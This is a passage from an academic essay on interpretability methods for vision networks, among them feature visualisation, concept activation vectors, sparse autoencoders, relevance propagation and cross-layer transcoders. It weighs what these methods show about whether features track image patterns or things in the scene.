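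A clear picture can also be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), the researchers built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when they visualise it. They took an existing feather unit *F* and an existing doughnut unit *D*, and trained a classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during optimisation. The circuit works like this, with *k* a very large number:

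- *B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)
- *C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))
- *A* = *B* + *C*

When the input is a photograph, *E* is 1, which forces *B* to zero, so the new unit *A* copies the feather unit. During visualization, *E* is 0, which forces *C* to zero, so *A* copies the doughnut unit. Geirhos and colleagues replaced every output unit of InceptionV1 with such a circuit, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical visualizations without changing its accuracy.

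Their next experiment used an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised its output units, fed the resulting images back in and compared the activity in each layer with the activity that photographs of the same category caused. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs from the same category and 0 means as similar as photographs from different categories. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. The network therefore processes a synthetic image of a cat largely differently from a photograph of one, even though both activate the "cat" output.

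Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on using feature visualizations to predict a unit's activations. If we know only the unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, the safest guess for its activation on any other image is halfway between the two values, which can be wrong by half the unit's range. No way of interpreting the visualization guarantees a smaller error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

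Despite the proof, visualization is still useful as one source of evidence among several. Schubert and colleagues' account of high-low frequency detectors also relied on photographs, artificial images and weights, and the comparison of routes involved output units rather than units in early layers. But the doughnut shows why a researcher must decide which images count when determining a feature's content. A teleosemanticist can dismiss the doughnut because no such synthetic image occurred in training, but it counts on Eliasmith's version of the indication view, which covers all stimulus conditions.

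### Concept activation vectors

A researcher can also start with a concept and look for a direction that matches it. Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for this purpose in 2018. The researcher collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and random images for comparison. She records a layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector **v** is perpendicular to the classifier's dividing surface and points towards the examples of the concept.

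The next step measures whether a class score depends on that direction. Write *f*(**x**) for the layer's activations on image **x**, and *h* for the score that the later layers compute from them for a class such as "zebra". The directional derivative

*S*(**x**) = ∇*h*(*f*(**x**)) · **v**

is the rate at which the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly towards "stripes". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which *S*(**x**) is positive.

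Suppose the layer has two units and **v** is (0.8, 0.6). If the zebra score's rates of change with respect to the two units are 0.5 and −0.2 for one photograph, then *S* is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the photograph counts towards the fraction. If the rates are −0.3 and 0.1 for another photograph, *S* is −0.18 and that photograph doesn't count. If *S* is positive for 70 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.7. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of *S*, so a tiny positive value counts as much as a large one.

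TCAV therefore draws on two views of content. The classifier finds a direction that indicates the concept, and the derivative measures what later layers do with that direction, as consumer-based and computational-role views require. But the derivative tests only the effect of **v** on the output, so it doesn't show that **v** represents stripes rather than something else the examples share. Vectors for one concept can also be inconsistent between layers.

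Räz argues that any set of examples has this problem. A concept's extension is the collection of things it applies to, and its meaning includes its connections with other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A few dozen images are only part of an extension, and many concepts fit them equally well. When we see a plane, the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars".

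TCAV helps to some extent, because the researcher can keep adding examples. Photographs of planes without horizontal bars would count against the shiny-tube reading. Räz also recommends checking whether independent methods agree, and using synthetic datasets in which the intermediate concepts have labels too. Agreement is less reassuring when the methods share a weakness. If Network Dissection and TCAV both used photographs in which every boundary had a frequency contrast, both could label a feature "boundary" when it actually detects frequency contrast.

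### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton applied to InceptionV1, find directions first and leave the naming for later. An encoder turns a layer's activations **x** into a long, mostly zero list of numbers **z**, and a decoder tries to rebuild **x** from it:

- **z** = max(0, *W*ₑ(**x** − **b**) + **c**)
- **x̂** = *W*_d **z** + **b**

Training adjusts the weights *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the constants **b** and **c** to minimise

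‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *z*ₖ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in **z**, with weight λ. Each column of *W*_d is a direction in the layer, and *z*ₖ is how active direction *k* is. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few values of **z**.

Labelling the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder can work better than labelling units. Suppose a layer has two units, and feathers produce activations of (1, 0), wire mesh (0, 1) and small print (0.71, 0.71). The first unit responds to both feathers and print, so neither label alone fits it. An autoencoder with a direction for each of the three could represent print as "print" at strength 1, or as "feathers" and "mesh" at strength 0.71 each. Both reproduce the activations, but the penalty on total strength is lower for "print" alone, which totals 1 rather than 1.42.

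Bau and colleagues found that single units match more concepts than random mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts that Network Dissection could match fell by 80%, although a corresponding change to the next layer would keep every output the same. Random mixtures are a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that units are better than directions that an autoencoder has selected for sparsity.

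Several studies in 2025 applied sparse autoencoders to large vision models. Stevens and colleagues trained them on the activations for individual image patches and measured their effect on later tasks. Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score, the average similarity of the images that activate a direction, weighted by how strongly they activate it, and checked it against people's judgements. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers an image generator, a model that handles both images and text, and DINOv2. It also uses directions to steer what the generator draws. On a smaller scale, Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found directions for recognisable aircraft structures, as well as some directions with mixed meanings.

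The training objective doesn't include people's concepts, so whether directions match those concepts must be tested separately. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched directions in CLIP and DINOv2 with attributes that people had labelled, such as a bird's striped belly. If striped bellies activate one direction in small birds and another in large ones, neither direction alone matches the attribute well. The matching procedure therefore picks the best direction, sets aside the images it accounts for, and looks for another to cover the rest. It stops when adding a direction no longer improves the match.

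Klotz and colleagues recognised that a match could come from the background or from something that usually accompanies the attribute. They therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid belly in one and a striped belly in the other. For the added attribute, they calculated

δ = (1 if any matched direction is active after the change, otherwise 0) − (the same before it)

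A response that matches the change well scores +1, no response scores 0, and a response in the wrong direction scores −1. Autoencoders with more directions matched the labels better but tended to have lower response scores. Having more directions creates more chances of matching a label by accident, so the response scores are more informative.

### Labels from language models

An autoencoder can produce thousands of directions, too many for people to label by hand. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method developed for language models. A captioning program describes each square of a four-by-four grid laid over an image. A language model then receives the caption and activation for each square of five images that strongly activate a direction, and proposes a label.

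To score the label, a language model uses it and the captions of ten other images to predict how strongly each image activates the direction. Five of the images activate it strongly and five are random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, so a perfect label gets 1 and a useless one gets about 0. This scoring method is another application of the indication view.

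Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. In every case, the reconstructions accounted for at least 89% of the variation in the activations, but average label scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one setup reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the labels carried information about the images. The scores mostly did not correlate with other measures of interpretability, including Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score.

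The language model labelled two directions "branches" and "water", and most of the 16 people surveyed gave similar answers. The model's scores for individual images correlated with people's scores at 0.62, but with only 14 images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the captions may have left out whatever the direction responds to. The captioning program was instructed to describe texture, shapes and colours, so a caption might mention a blurred area without saying whether an object ends there.

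### Images that separate boundaries from frequency contrasts

Methods that use labelled images cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in those images. Suppose a researcher tests a high-low frequency detector at 200 positions in ordinary photographs. The detector fires at the 100 positions that have both an object boundary and a frequency contrast, and is silent at the other 100, which have neither. The labels "boundary" and "frequency contrast" then get the same overlap score and the same correlation, and a linear classifier trained on either label finds the same direction, even if the researcher adds more photographs of this kind.

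Pairs of images that differ in one attribute don't always help either. Changing a bird's belly from solid to striped separates the belly from the background, but it changes the pictured bird and the pixel pattern at the same time. To separate boundary from frequency contrast, the image set must include images that have one without the other, such as the flat printed sheet or the two equally sharp objects.

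Even then, an average can hide the difference. If the researcher adds ten positions on printed sheets and ten between equally sharp objects, the detector should fire at the first ten but not at the second. Its overlap with "frequency contrast" is still 1, and its overlap with "boundary" falls only to 100/120, or 0.83, still an excellent score by Network Dissection's standards. On the 20 new positions alone, "frequency contrast" predicts every response correctly and "boundary" predicts none.

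## How methods trace concepts from layer to layer

Several methods measure which earlier features drive a feature and what later layers do with it, which researchers can't learn just from knowing which images activate it. The methods use these connections to choose or revise the feature's label. Connections to both earlier and later layers matter on computational-role views, and those to later layers also matter on consumer-based views.

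### Ranking images by relevance

Suppose a later unit computes

*y* = max(0, *u* + 4*v* − 6)

where *u* and *v* are the activations of two earlier units. On image A, *u* is 5 and *v* is 0, so the sum is −1 and *y* is 0. On image B, *u* is 3 and *v* is 2, so *y* is 5. A researcher who chose examples by activation would use image A to illustrate *u*, even though *u* had no effect on *y* there.

A simple measure of that effect is gradient times activation, which multiplies *u* by the rate at which *y* changes with *u*. On image A, a small change in *u* leaves *y* at 0, so *u* scores 0. On image B, the rate is 1, so *u* scores 3, while *v* scores 4 × 2 = 8. By this measure, image B illustrates *u* better.

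Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build on a related procedure called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for one output, such as "dog", divides that score among the units one layer below, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. If unit *j* has relevance *R*(*j*), its input *i* receives

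*R*(*i* ← *j*) = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*(*j*)

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the input's activation times its weight, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of these products over all inputs. If *y* has a relevance of 5 on image B, *u* receives 3/11 of it, about 1.4, and *v* receives 8/11, about 3.6. On image A, the later unit is inactive and has no relevance to pass on.

Concept Relevance Propagation changes this procedure at a chosen layer, where the researcher keeps the relevance of one channel (the same unit at every position) and sets the rest to zero before continuing towards the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the image affected the "dog" score through that channel. The researcher can also collect the images on which the channel was most relevant, instead of those on which it was most active.

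Ranking images by activation can suggest a different label for a channel than ranking them by relevance. In a VGG-16 classifier, several channels were highly relevant at a watermark in a photograph of a safe. The images that activated these channels most suggested "white strokes", but the images on which they were most relevant suggested "written characters". One of the channels helped the network to recognise whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs often had similar watermarks. It also helped with pumas and spider webs, by responding to whiskers and threads. "White strokes" covers all of these cases, although "written characters" describes the channel's main use.

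Relevance can also distinguish channels that activation would group together. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all fire at buttons or keys. On a photograph of a laptop, a channel for keyboard layouts raised the score for "laptop", and two channels for round buttons lowered it. On a photograph of a remote control, the effects on the score for "remote control" were nearly the reverse. The fourth channel fired at both photographs but contributed little, and mattered most for typewriter keyboards. These chosen examples don't establish how common such differences are, but they show why "button" would be an incomplete label for all four channels.

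Much of a network's activity may have little effect on its output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measured how much units in ResNet-50, another image classifier, contributed to its output. These contributions were concentrated in fewer positions than the units' activations were.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether relevance helps people understand a network. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which relied on a black border around some photographs, and showed people explanations of each network's answers, with 25 participants for each explanation method. Participants using Concept Relevance Propagation correctly recognised an effect of the border 89.1% of the time and its absence 72.6% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, participants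 rated Concept Relevance Propagation the least clear method. The study is good evidence that the explanations reveal what a network uses, but a black border is an image pattern, so the study doesn't test whether the explanations can identify distal content.

Ranking examples by relevance has a drawback when the aim is to label a single feature. The boundary unit described earlier computes max(0, *n* − 1), where *n* is the number of cues present. On a printed sheet with a frequency contrast but no edge or colour contrast, the unit outputs 0, so the frequency detector has no relevance. At a hummingbird's outline with all three cues, the unit outputs 2 and the detector's relevance is 1. Ranking by relevance would therefore remove the printed sheets from the detector's examples and make "boundary" look like a better label for it than it is.

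The frequency detector was equally active in both cases, and the difference came from the colour and edge detectors, so that result supports a consumer-based view less than its defenders might hope. Similarly, image B outranks image A only because *v* is active, so images chosen to illustrate *u* will tend to show whatever *v* responds to. Relevance also measures how much something contributes to an answer, whether or not the answer is right, so a watermark that pushes the network towards a wrong answer can be as relevant to that answer as a real safe is to the right one.

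### Splitting a unit by the circuits that drive it

Other methods trace concepts back towards the input. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) try to separate the meanings of a unit that responds to unrelated things. They assume that each meaning has its own circuit, a set of earlier units that drive the unit when that meaning applies.

They take the 100 images that activate the unit most. For each image, they score every unit *i* in the layer below by gradient times activation:

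*R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · ∂*a*/∂*a*ᵢ

where *a* is the activation of the unit they want to split. The result is a list of scores for each image. A clustering procedure then sorts the lists into a chosen number of groups, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. A new image belongs to the virtual unit whose typical scores are closest to its own.

For example, suppose a unit gives a weight of 1 to both a fur unit and a unit for narrow passages. A dog produces scores of (4, 0) and a maze produces scores of (0, 4). The first unit's activation is 4 in both cases, but the scores distinguish the dog from the maze.

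Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to units near the end of three versions of ResNet. They split one unit into two virtual units, one for lipstick and one for boars. To judge the splits, they cropped each image to the part relevant to the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were within and between groups. PURE separated the crops better than clustering the layer's activations did, and almost as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2.

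Dreyer and colleagues explain the advantage of circuits over activations with a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The activations of the whole layer also reflect an aeroplane or a boat elsewhere in the photograph, whereas these objects have little effect on the unit's circuit. No people judged the groups, and the researchers acknowledge that CLIP's measure of similarity may differ from a person's judgment.

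PURE suggests a partial answer to the disjunction problem. If separate circuits activate a unit for lipstick and for boars, that is a reason to assign the unit two contents instead of the single content "lipstick or boar". High-low frequency detectors seem to be a different case, because their strongest inputs all come from the same fine-texture and coarse-texture groups. If those inputs produce similar scores for feathers and watermarks, the method gives no reason to split a detector into "boundary" and "watermark", which favours the single label "frequency contrast".

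Different circuits can detect the same content. In InceptionV1, for example, separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads both drive later dog-head units. PURE might split such a unit in two, even though both halves respond to dog heads. Its clustering procedure also returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so finding two groups is not by itself evidence that a unit has two meanings.

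### Visual Concept Connectome

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, map the connections between concepts at many depths without a list of labels. They start with 50 photographs of one class. They divide each photograph into regions where the activations in the highest layer they study are similar, then subdivide those regions using the activations of the next layer down, and so on.

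They next blank out everything outside each region, run the region through the network and cluster the results separately for each layer. Each cluster counts as a concept, which people name by looking at its regions.

The links between concepts extend TCAV, which measures how a direction affects a class score. Let **v** be the direction for an earlier concept, **q** the centre of a later cluster and *F* the computation between the two layers. For a region *x* in the later cluster, with earlier activations **h**, define

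*S*(*x*) = −∇‖*F*(**h**) − **q**‖ · **v**

If *S* is positive, a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to the centre of the later concept. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which *S* is positive, so, as in TCAV, the size of each effect doesn't matter.

For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, clusters that look like wheels and asphalt contribute to a later cluster that looks like a wheel on a road. Kowal and colleagues also mapped every layer of three networks for ten classes. The number of concepts peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the networks, and fell to two in the final layer, usually one for the object and one for its background. The method may explain part of this decline, because it gets the regions for earlier layers by subdividing those for later ones.

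Two tests support the maps. When the researchers pushed activations away from a concept they had found, accuracy fell faster than when they pushed in a random direction. Concepts with stronger paths to a class also tended to produce higher scores for that class when the network was given only those concepts' regions.

The maps can help someone correcting a network to locate its mistakes. For example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. It had processed the wheel and handlebars much as it would for a tricycle, but from the second of four layers onwards, its activations for the collapsible hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts. The map doesn't show whether the relevant cluster represents hoods or hood-shaped patterns, because both would occupy the same regions of the photographs.

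### Describing CLIP's neurons by their later effects

In CLIP's vision transformer, every layer adds to a vector for each image patch and to an extra vector, the class token, whose final value becomes the network's output. CLIP learned to give images and their captions similar outputs, so researchers can compare any direction in the output with words.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, use this to describe neurons by what they contribute to the output. A neuron's direct contribution is almost the same for every image, so it isn't informative. Switching a neuron off doesn't reveal much either, because other neurons often compensate. They therefore measure a narrower effect, in which the neuron changes a patch's list and later attention heads carry the change to the class token:

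φ = Σ *p*ᵢ α*ᵢ* (*P* *W* **w**)

The sum covers every patch *i* and every later attention head. *p*ᵢ is the neuron's activation at the patch, αᵢ is the head's attention to the patch, and **w** is the fixed vector that the neuron adds when active. *W* is the head's fixed transformation, and *P* converts the result into the output space. If the activation is 2 and the head's attention to the patch is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6 times a fixed vector. If no later head attends to the patch, the contribution is zero, however active the neuron is.

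One test on a 12-layer version of CLIP replaced these effects with their averages, which removes any information about the particular image. For all neurons in layer 9, the table compares the results with those from the same test on the neurons' total effects.

| Effect | ImageNet accuracy after averaging it out | Variation along a single direction |
|---|---|---|
| Through later attention heads | 29.6% | 48.2% |
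| Total, with compensation by other neurons | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Each neuron's effect through later attention heads was large on fewer than 2% of images. On the other images, replacing the effect with its average hardly changed accuracy. Replacing the effect with its main direction, scaled for each image, also reduced accuracy very little.

Because that direction lies in a space shared with text, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it as a weighted sum of a few words or phrases. One neuron's direction corresponded to "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", among others. Four phrases described a neuron only roughly, but with 128 per neuron, accuracy came close to the original.

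Researchers used text descriptions of neurons to design misleading pictures. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they found the neurons that push the output most strongly from "dog" towards "deer" and collected other words from those neurons' descriptions. A language model then wrote image prompts combining a dog with the things those words named, and an image generator drew them. CLIP classified 22.7% of these pictures as deer, compared with 6.3% when the words came from total effects and 0.3% when they came from random neurons. Success rates for four other pairs of classes were between 5.3% and 8.0%. The descriptions evidently capture real influences on the output, but these influences are usually too weak to change the classification.

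The analysis leaves out some of a neuron's effects, such as changing which patches later heads attend to. Its descriptions also fit the evidence candidate more closely than the other three, since they show which captions a neuron favours. A neuron could favour both "yacht" and "cabriolet" because it responds to a shape or texture that yachts and cabriolets share. A label based on that shape or texture would be quite different from one based on the captions, even though the neuron's effect on the output would be the same.

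### Dictionaries that span several layers

A sparse autoencoder produces a separate list of directions for each layer. Researchers have recently developed related methods that connect layers, at first mostly for language models.

A transcoder imitates part of a network's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. Transformers alternate attention with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that act on each patch separately. The transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. *DifFRACT* (2026) explains that the link between two features is the same number for every input on a path through MLPs alone. If the earlier feature's decoder is (1, 2) and the later feature's encoder is (0.5, 0.25), the link is 1 × 0.5 + 2 ×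 0.25 = 1.

Attention makes it harder to trace concepts between layers because it moves information by different amounts on different inputs. *DifFRACT* applies transcoders to FLUX.1, which generates images from text, and holds attention fixed as it was for each prompt. Each resulting circuit therefore describes how the network handled one prompt rather than a general rule.

A crosscoder reads several layers at once. *fmxcoders* (2026) defines it as a single sparse code, **z**, with an encoder *E*ₗ and a decoder *D*ₗ for each layer *l*:

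- **z** = *s*(Σₗ *E*ₗ**x**ₗ + **b**)
- **x̂**ₗ = *D*ₗ**z** + **c**ₗ

Here **x**ₗ is the layer's activations, *s* keeps only a few entries of the code, and **b** and **c**ₗ are constants. Each entry of **z** thus has a direction in every layer, and the method treats these directions as one feature.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the reason for this design is that separate transcoders for each layer would tend to find the same feature repeatedly, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once and show its effects at several depths.

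Researchers build what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the MLP outputs. They can then draw an attribution graph, whose links show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to networks that handle both images and text, with a separate transcoder for each layer. It adds "error nodes" to the graphs to represent the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoders failed to predict.

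In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP and three image collections. Averaged over layers, the transcoders' predictions accounted for 85% to 95% of the variation in the MLP outputs. For the CLIP version with larger patches, the best transcoder accounted for at least 96% in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders preserved accuracy best in later layers, or when the researchers replaced only the class token's computation.

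They measured how much each earlier layer contributes to a later output by projecting its contribution **c** onto the whole prediction **ŷ**:

score = (**c** · **ŷ**) / ‖**ŷ**‖²

If two layers contribute (3, 0) and (1, 2), the prediction is their sum, (4, 2), and their scores are 12/20 = 0.6 and 8/20 = 0.4. For image patches, each layer's output depended mostly on features read at that same layer, while the class token drew on features from many layers. Keeping only the four highest-scoring layers recovered the original accuracy, and removing just the highest-scoring layer reduced it substantially.

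These scores compare whole layers, so they don't show that any one feature persists from layer to layer. The patch results suggest that cross-layer features may be less useful for describing parts of an image than for describing how CLIP computes its output. A replacement model is a second network trained to imitate the first, and it could make the same predictions using different features. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original network, which researchers can test by intervening on that network.

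*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a method for convolutional networks that intervenes on the original network. The method removes a feature's direction from one layer, finds which activations change most in the next, and matches that change to the most similar autoencoder direction there. One circuit in the study ends with a feature that feeds three others, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to detect dog legs.

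### Concept vectors that disagree between layers

A crosscoder assumes that one feature can have directions in several layers, but it is not obvious when features in two layers carry the same concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, propose a strict test for the concept vectors that TCAV uses. Let *f* be the computation that turns the activations **a**₁ of an earlier layer into the activations **a**₂ of a later one. Concept vectors **v**₁ and **v**₂ are consistent if, for every input,

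*f*(**a**₁ + **v**₁) = **a**₂ + **v**₂

Adding the concept in the earlier layer must have exactly the same effect as adding it in the later one. Even a simple network can fail this test. Suppose *f*(*a*) = max(0, *a* − 1) and both vectors add 1. If *a* starts at 2, the later activation rises from 1 to 2, which passes the test. If *a* starts at 0.2, the later activation rises only from 0 to 0.2, so no single value of **v**₂ is right in both cases.

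Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth *f*, the equation can hold only if *f* is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of **v**₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form. They also compared vectors for "striped" in neighbouring layers of a ResNet-50. The vectors were closer to consistent than random ones, but a mismatch remained even when the researchers optimised **v**₂ to reduce it.

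The inconsistency can change the conclusions. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on drawings of coloured shapes and tested how the concept "cross" affected the class "solid red squares". Crosses appeared to make the class more likely in one layer and less likely in the next, although linear classifiers could identify shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to matter for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

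To see how common such conflicts are, they calculated

consistency = |2(*s* − 0.5)|

where *s* is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is higher than that of random vectors. If three layers out of four agree, the result is 0.5, and if they divide evenly, it is 0. The average was 0.841 for the drawings and 0.868 for ImageNet. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less.

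Nicolson and colleagues speculate that vectors from different layers represent different components of the same concept. This is plausible, but their test can't establish it, because two states could both represent stripes and still differ in some of their effects. An early state has yet to go through processing that a later one has already undergone. If layers had to be exactly consistent to share a concept, almost no concept would be shared from one layer to the next.

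*GCAV* (2025) aligns the vectors to remove the inconsistency. It trains a small network to move vectors with the same label closer together, whatever layers they come from, and to separate them from vectors based on random images. This could give researchers one vector per label. But the training starts from the assumption that "striped" in layer 3 and "striped" in layer 4 are the same concept, so the agreement it produces is not evidence that they are the same concept in the original network.

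### Three criteria for the same concept

One way to match features across layers is to count two as the same if they are active on the same images. Crosscoders tend to match features this way, because one code can reconstruct several layers efficiently when their directions tend to be active together. But the three-cue boundary unit and its frequency detector agree at 91% of positions, which gives a correlation of 0.82. A crosscoder with a limited number of features might therefore merge them, even though the detector fires when only a frequency contrast is present and the boundary unit does not.

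Comparing directions is even less reliable when layers use different coordinates. If a layer only swaps two activations, the direction (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The two directions carry the same information, but their cosine similarity is 0. Comparing directions makes more sense in transformers, where each layer adds its output to the activations it receives and a direction can pass through unchanged. Even then, a later layer may respond to that direction differently.

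Comparing features by their effects takes into account how the network uses them, and Nicolson and colleagues' test is an especially demanding version of this comparison. Lepori and colleagues' edits to CLIP's information about matching objects reliably changed the answer at layer 5 but not in deeper layers, so the information in those layers is not equivalent when judged by its effects. A criterion based on activation would probably treat it as the same.

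Features with different contents can have the same effect. The boundary unit weights its three cues equally, so the detectors for those cues all have the same effect on it. Treating them as the same concept is right if they all represent boundaries, but wrong if they represent three different image patterns. Whether similar effects are enough for the same concept therefore depends on which candidate for content is correct, and using the effects to choose the candidate would assume an answer.

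### Links between layers and the scene

Relevance scores and attribution graphs depend only on a network's weights and activations, so they can't distinguish a real hummingbird from a print that yields the same pixels. A strong link between a frequency detector and a boundary unit could equally mean that the network infers an object's edge from one surface being in focus and another not, or that it infers a pictured outline from a finely detailed patch of pixels next to a smooth one.

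Links are much better evidence about how a network uses a feature. If the activity of AlexNet's unit 1199 proved highly relevant to the "monarch" output, and removing the unit made AlexNet worse at recognising monarchs, a defender of a consumer-based view would have the evidence for the label "monarch" that is still missing. Even then, the unit might represent only an orange and black pattern, because AlexNet could use that pattern to recognise monarchs.

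## Evidence on whether features track image patterns or things in the scene

To separate an image pattern from its cause in the scene, experimenters draw or edit images so that the cues change while the pictured thing stays the same, or the other way round. The results can support three different claims about a property:

- **Decodable:** a researcher can train a decoder to recover the property from the activations.
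- **Used:** changing that information inside the network changes its later processing or its output.
- **Stable:** the response stays the same when the cues in the image change but the property does not.

A property can be decodable without being used, like the information about matching objects in CLIP's deeper layers. A feature can also be unstable even though other units use it. For example, boundary units in mixed3b use the high-low frequency detectors, which depend on a single cue. The three-cue boundary unit is more stable. If an outline loses its frequency contrast but keeps its edge and its colour contrast, the unit's activation falls from 2 to 1 but the unit stays active.

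### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers rely more on surface texture than on shape. Many researchers had assumed that a classifier recognises a car by combining edges into wheels and windows, and those into a whole shape. The team made 1,280 images by combining photographs of objects with photographs of textures, using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of the images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

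People and four classifiers assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The table covers only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference for texture depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the redrawn images. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the original. It was also more accurate than the original under nearly every image distortion they tried, apart from blurring.

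Another comparison shows that classifying ImageNet photographs requires little information about their layout. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right category among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. The same design did so for 10.0% of the redrawn photographs when it was trained and tested on them.

In this study, texture means a region of an image with the same statistics throughout, so it is an image pattern. Shape means the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. A contour in a picture is also an arrangement of pixels, so even a network that always chose shape might represent nothing beyond the image. The picture of a cat with elephant skin doesn't show a real animal that could make one answer correct, and the researchers told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

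On the indication view, the result suggests that ResNet-50's "elephant" output indicates elephant skin better than it indicates an elephant's outline, at least on images like these. A teleosemanticist could draw a weaker conclusion, because skin and outline were nearly always both present when the network classified elephants correctly in the original training photographs. For the network trained on redrawn photographs, texture no longer reliably accompanied correct classification, so the outline is a better candidate for what its features represent.

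### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the textures in the cue-conflict images also carried colour and fragments of outline, and that style transfer spread the textures over the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

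They also object that a preference between conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network depends on either one. Suppose the right texture adds 3 to a category's score, the right shape adds 2.5, and the network recognises a category whenever its score is above 2. If an image has a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, "elephant" scores 3 and "cat" scores 2.5, so the network always classifies it as an elephant. But if a photograph of an elephant lost only its texture, "elephant" would still score 2.5, which is enough for the network to recognise it.

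Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the tiles. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts. They showed the images to 12 networks and to 20 people, who this time saw written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

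| | Texture reduced | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed from the images, and almost three quarters when the parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Their networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

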